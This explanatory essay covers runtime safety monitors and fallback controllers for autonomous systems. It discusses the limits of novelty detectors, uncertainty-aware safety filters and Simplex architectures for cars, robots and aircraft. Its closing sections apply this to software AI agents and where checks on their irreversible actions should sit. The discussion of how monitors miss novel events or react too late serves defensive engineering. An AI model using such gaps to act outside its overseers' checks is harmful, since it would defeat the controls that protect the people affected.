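For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would achieve that if errors in successive frames were independent. They usually aren't, because whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a patch of shiny tarmac, is still in view 0.1 s later. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 s, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time. The car in the braking example has less than 1 m to spare in its 54 m gap, so it would hit the obstacle unless its reaction time already includes the wait.

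The 99% detection rate is also uncertain, because researchers can measure it only on novelties they already have examples of, such as photographs of mattresses kept out of the training data. If the detector caught only 50% of the events that nobody has collected, one alarm in 20,000 would be real instead of one in 10,000, and nobody watching the alarms would notice the difference. Researchers can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how often new types of event occur, but not how many of them a detector will flag.

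### Robots that treat uncertainty as danger

Roboticists have built monitors that also act on what they detect. One kind, called a safety filter, checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter built on a world model learned from camera images. An ensemble of networks predicts what each action will lead to. The filter treats strong disagreement between their predictions as a failure, alongside known failures such as a toppled block. Inside the world model, it learns which states still allow it to avoid both kinds of failure, and which actions do so. In use, it overrides the main controller whenever a proposed action would leave too little margin for avoiding failure.

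In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, it failed in 41% of attempts with no filter, 30% with an older filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the new one. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that did not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, at 18%, but ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

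Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement by conformal prediction on familiar data. This guarantees that familiar movements rarely trigger false alarms, but it does not limit how many novel movements stay below the threshold and go undetected. Safety depends on the detection rate, which has to be measured by experiment. They state that the method does not guarantee zero failures. It also assumes that no unknown disturbances appear during operation, which nobody can promise in an open environment.

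A system can also become gradually more cautious as its uncertainty grows. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) applies this approach to a network that estimates an obstacle's distance and direction. It finds the largest ratio of the network's error to its reported uncertainty on familiar data, excluding outliers, then multiplies that ratio by the current uncertainty to set a safety margin during use. In one simulation, a car whose network had trained on small round obstacles encountered large squares, triangles and stars. It collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with a standard filter, but never with the adaptive margin. A simulated walking robot in fog collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with the adaptive one.

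How useful this was depended on the measure of uncertainty. The car got stuck in 3.9% of runs with one measure and in 66.3% with an ensemble. Even with the better measure, the margin covered the car's true distance from the obstacle only about 21% of the time. The car avoided collisions although the margin was usually too small, so the result gives little reason to expect the same with other obstacles. Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance, because the conformal guarantee that inspired their method does not hold for novel inputs.

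Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warnings of failure inside a robot's controller. OpenVLA is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered its success in simulated tasks from 57 to 17 out of 100. The researchers trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. It rated a step close to failure as riskier than an ordinary one 97.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the classifier was used on images shifted sideways, without being retrained, the figure fell to 68.9%.

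The same classifier raised 3.32 warnings per episode on unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on unaltered images too, but they show that a classifier can score highly and still raise frequent alarms. The training and test episodes shared their starting positions, so the score of 0.972 may be too favourable. Mahato and Ren present the result as evidence that the activations contain a signal, not as a working predictor, and they do not test whether a warning leaves enough time to respond safely.

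### When the warning comes too late

Berger and colleagues found that an ensemble's predictions can agree while its errors grow. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The ensemble predictions in Seo and colleagues' safety filter continued to agree until the car crashed.

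Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings a moment later. When the error grows, the filter widens the range of possible next states it covers and bases its action on the worst one. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures with four methods under three conditions. When the world model received images ten steps old, their method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing method. In simulated tests with altered conditions, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often left the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal point out that failing is worse than stalling, because a failure is irreversible and a stalled robot can try again.

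They describe their method as reactive and say it gives no formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late. Suppose the car in the braking example is driving at 20 m/s on dry tarmac towards an icy stretch, where its 54 m gap is safe only up to about 9 m/s. Slowing to that speed on the dry part takes 20 m of reaction distance and 27 m of braking, so the warning must come about 47 m before the ice. A monitor that compares expected with actual grip gives its warning only once the tyres are on the ice, when the car needs 220 m to stop.

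A thermometer or a camera might warn of ice early enough, but only because an engineer had thought of ice and knew what usually comes before it. Comparing predictions with observations doesn't require anyone to anticipate the event, so it is more promising for unlisted events. It works for events that begin with small, harmless errors.

### A verified controller in reserve

The usual fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Lui Sha. A complicated controller that nobody can verify normally runs the system, and a verified decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when danger approaches. Engineers don't need to prove anything about the complicated controller because, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, the system remains under proper control even if that controller has bugs.

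Most of the difficulty is in timing the switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely despite the system's inertia. The module has to switch while the state is still recoverable, so engineers shrink the set by the furthest the system could move before the next check.

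Suppose that the module in our car checks every 0.1 s, the unverified controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the backup simply brakes. At 20 m/s, the backup needs 53.3 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. In the next 0.1 s, though, the car could cover 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 54.6 m. The module therefore has to switch as soon as the gap falls below about 57 m. To guarantee safety, engineers have to prove that:

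- from every recoverable state, the backup keeps the car in recoverable states
- wherever the module leaves the unverified controller in charge, no command can take the car out of the recoverable set before the next check
- the margin also covers errors in the measured speed and gap, and any delay in the switch itself.

All three proofs use the same model of the car and the road. On ice, the backup needs 220 m, so a car that switches at 57 m hits the obstacle even though the module and the backup both work as designed. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but a bad model affects the backup as well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex to supervise learned controllers that rely on open-world assumptions, and it also describes the backup as safe over a defined operating envelope. A novel event may take the system outside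 that envelope.

Newer versions relax parts of the design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches between several backups and computes the recoverable region for the current context while the robot is running. This gives the main controller more freedom, but the regions still depend on what the engineers identified at design time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. It proves that simulated groups of F-16 aircraft avoid collisions even when neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the checks still have to predict how the aircraft will move.

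*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, once the backup controller takes over, it stays in charge forever. A car built that way, with a false alarm every ten seconds, would lose its main controller almost as soon as it set off. The paper's design can return control to the main controller and retrains it on its mistakes, but engineers then have to show that the return is safe too.

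The backup should also differ from the main system. "GURU" reports that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Similarly, if both of a car's controllers rely on the same camera, fog can disable them together.

### Three kinds of stopping

A car has the easiest fallback, because it can stop. From 20 m/s on a dry road, this takes a little over four seconds, so the backup's assumptions need to hold only briefly. But stopping in the fast lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new danger. If the safe state is the hard shoulder, the backup must also be able to change lanes, and the proof has to cover the cars in those lanes. A shared false alarm, such as one caused by unusual evening light, could also stop a thousand robotaxis at once and block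 ambulances.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must keep it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. This works because the danger is specific and the sky above is usually empty. The manoeuvre doesn't help with an unfamiliar engine fault, and somebody still has to land the aircraft afterwards. If the nearest runway is two hours away, the fallback has to remain safe for about 1,700 times as long as the car's. Avoiding false alarms also matters far more for an aircraft than for a car, since every unnecessary manoeuvre carries its own risk.

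A software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers, can stop at any moment, but stopping may not make anything safe. If an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong address, ending the program does not bring the list back. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance when the agent has shut down a hospital's old booking system but has not yet started the new one.

An agent is in a recoverable state while somebody can still undo any damage, and a single command, such as one that sends an email, can end that state. A filter that reacts only after its predictions fail would act after the email was sent, so the check has to come before each irreversible action. "GURU" puts its safeguard there, as a rules engine between learned agents and validated software.

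Engineers can also make more actions reversible. They can hold outgoing payments for an hour, keep deleted files for 30 days, or let the agent work on a copy of a database until a person approves the changes. These measures work whatever caused the mistake, so they cover some events that nobody foresaw, but they add delay.

Rollbacks work only inside systems the agent's owner controls. Once a message or file reaches somebody else's computer, the owner cannot restore the earlier state. Somebody also has to identify irreversible actions beforehand, and these may look harmless. Writing a line to a log is normally trivial, but if the line contains a password and the log is public, anyone may have copied it by the time a monitor detects the leak.
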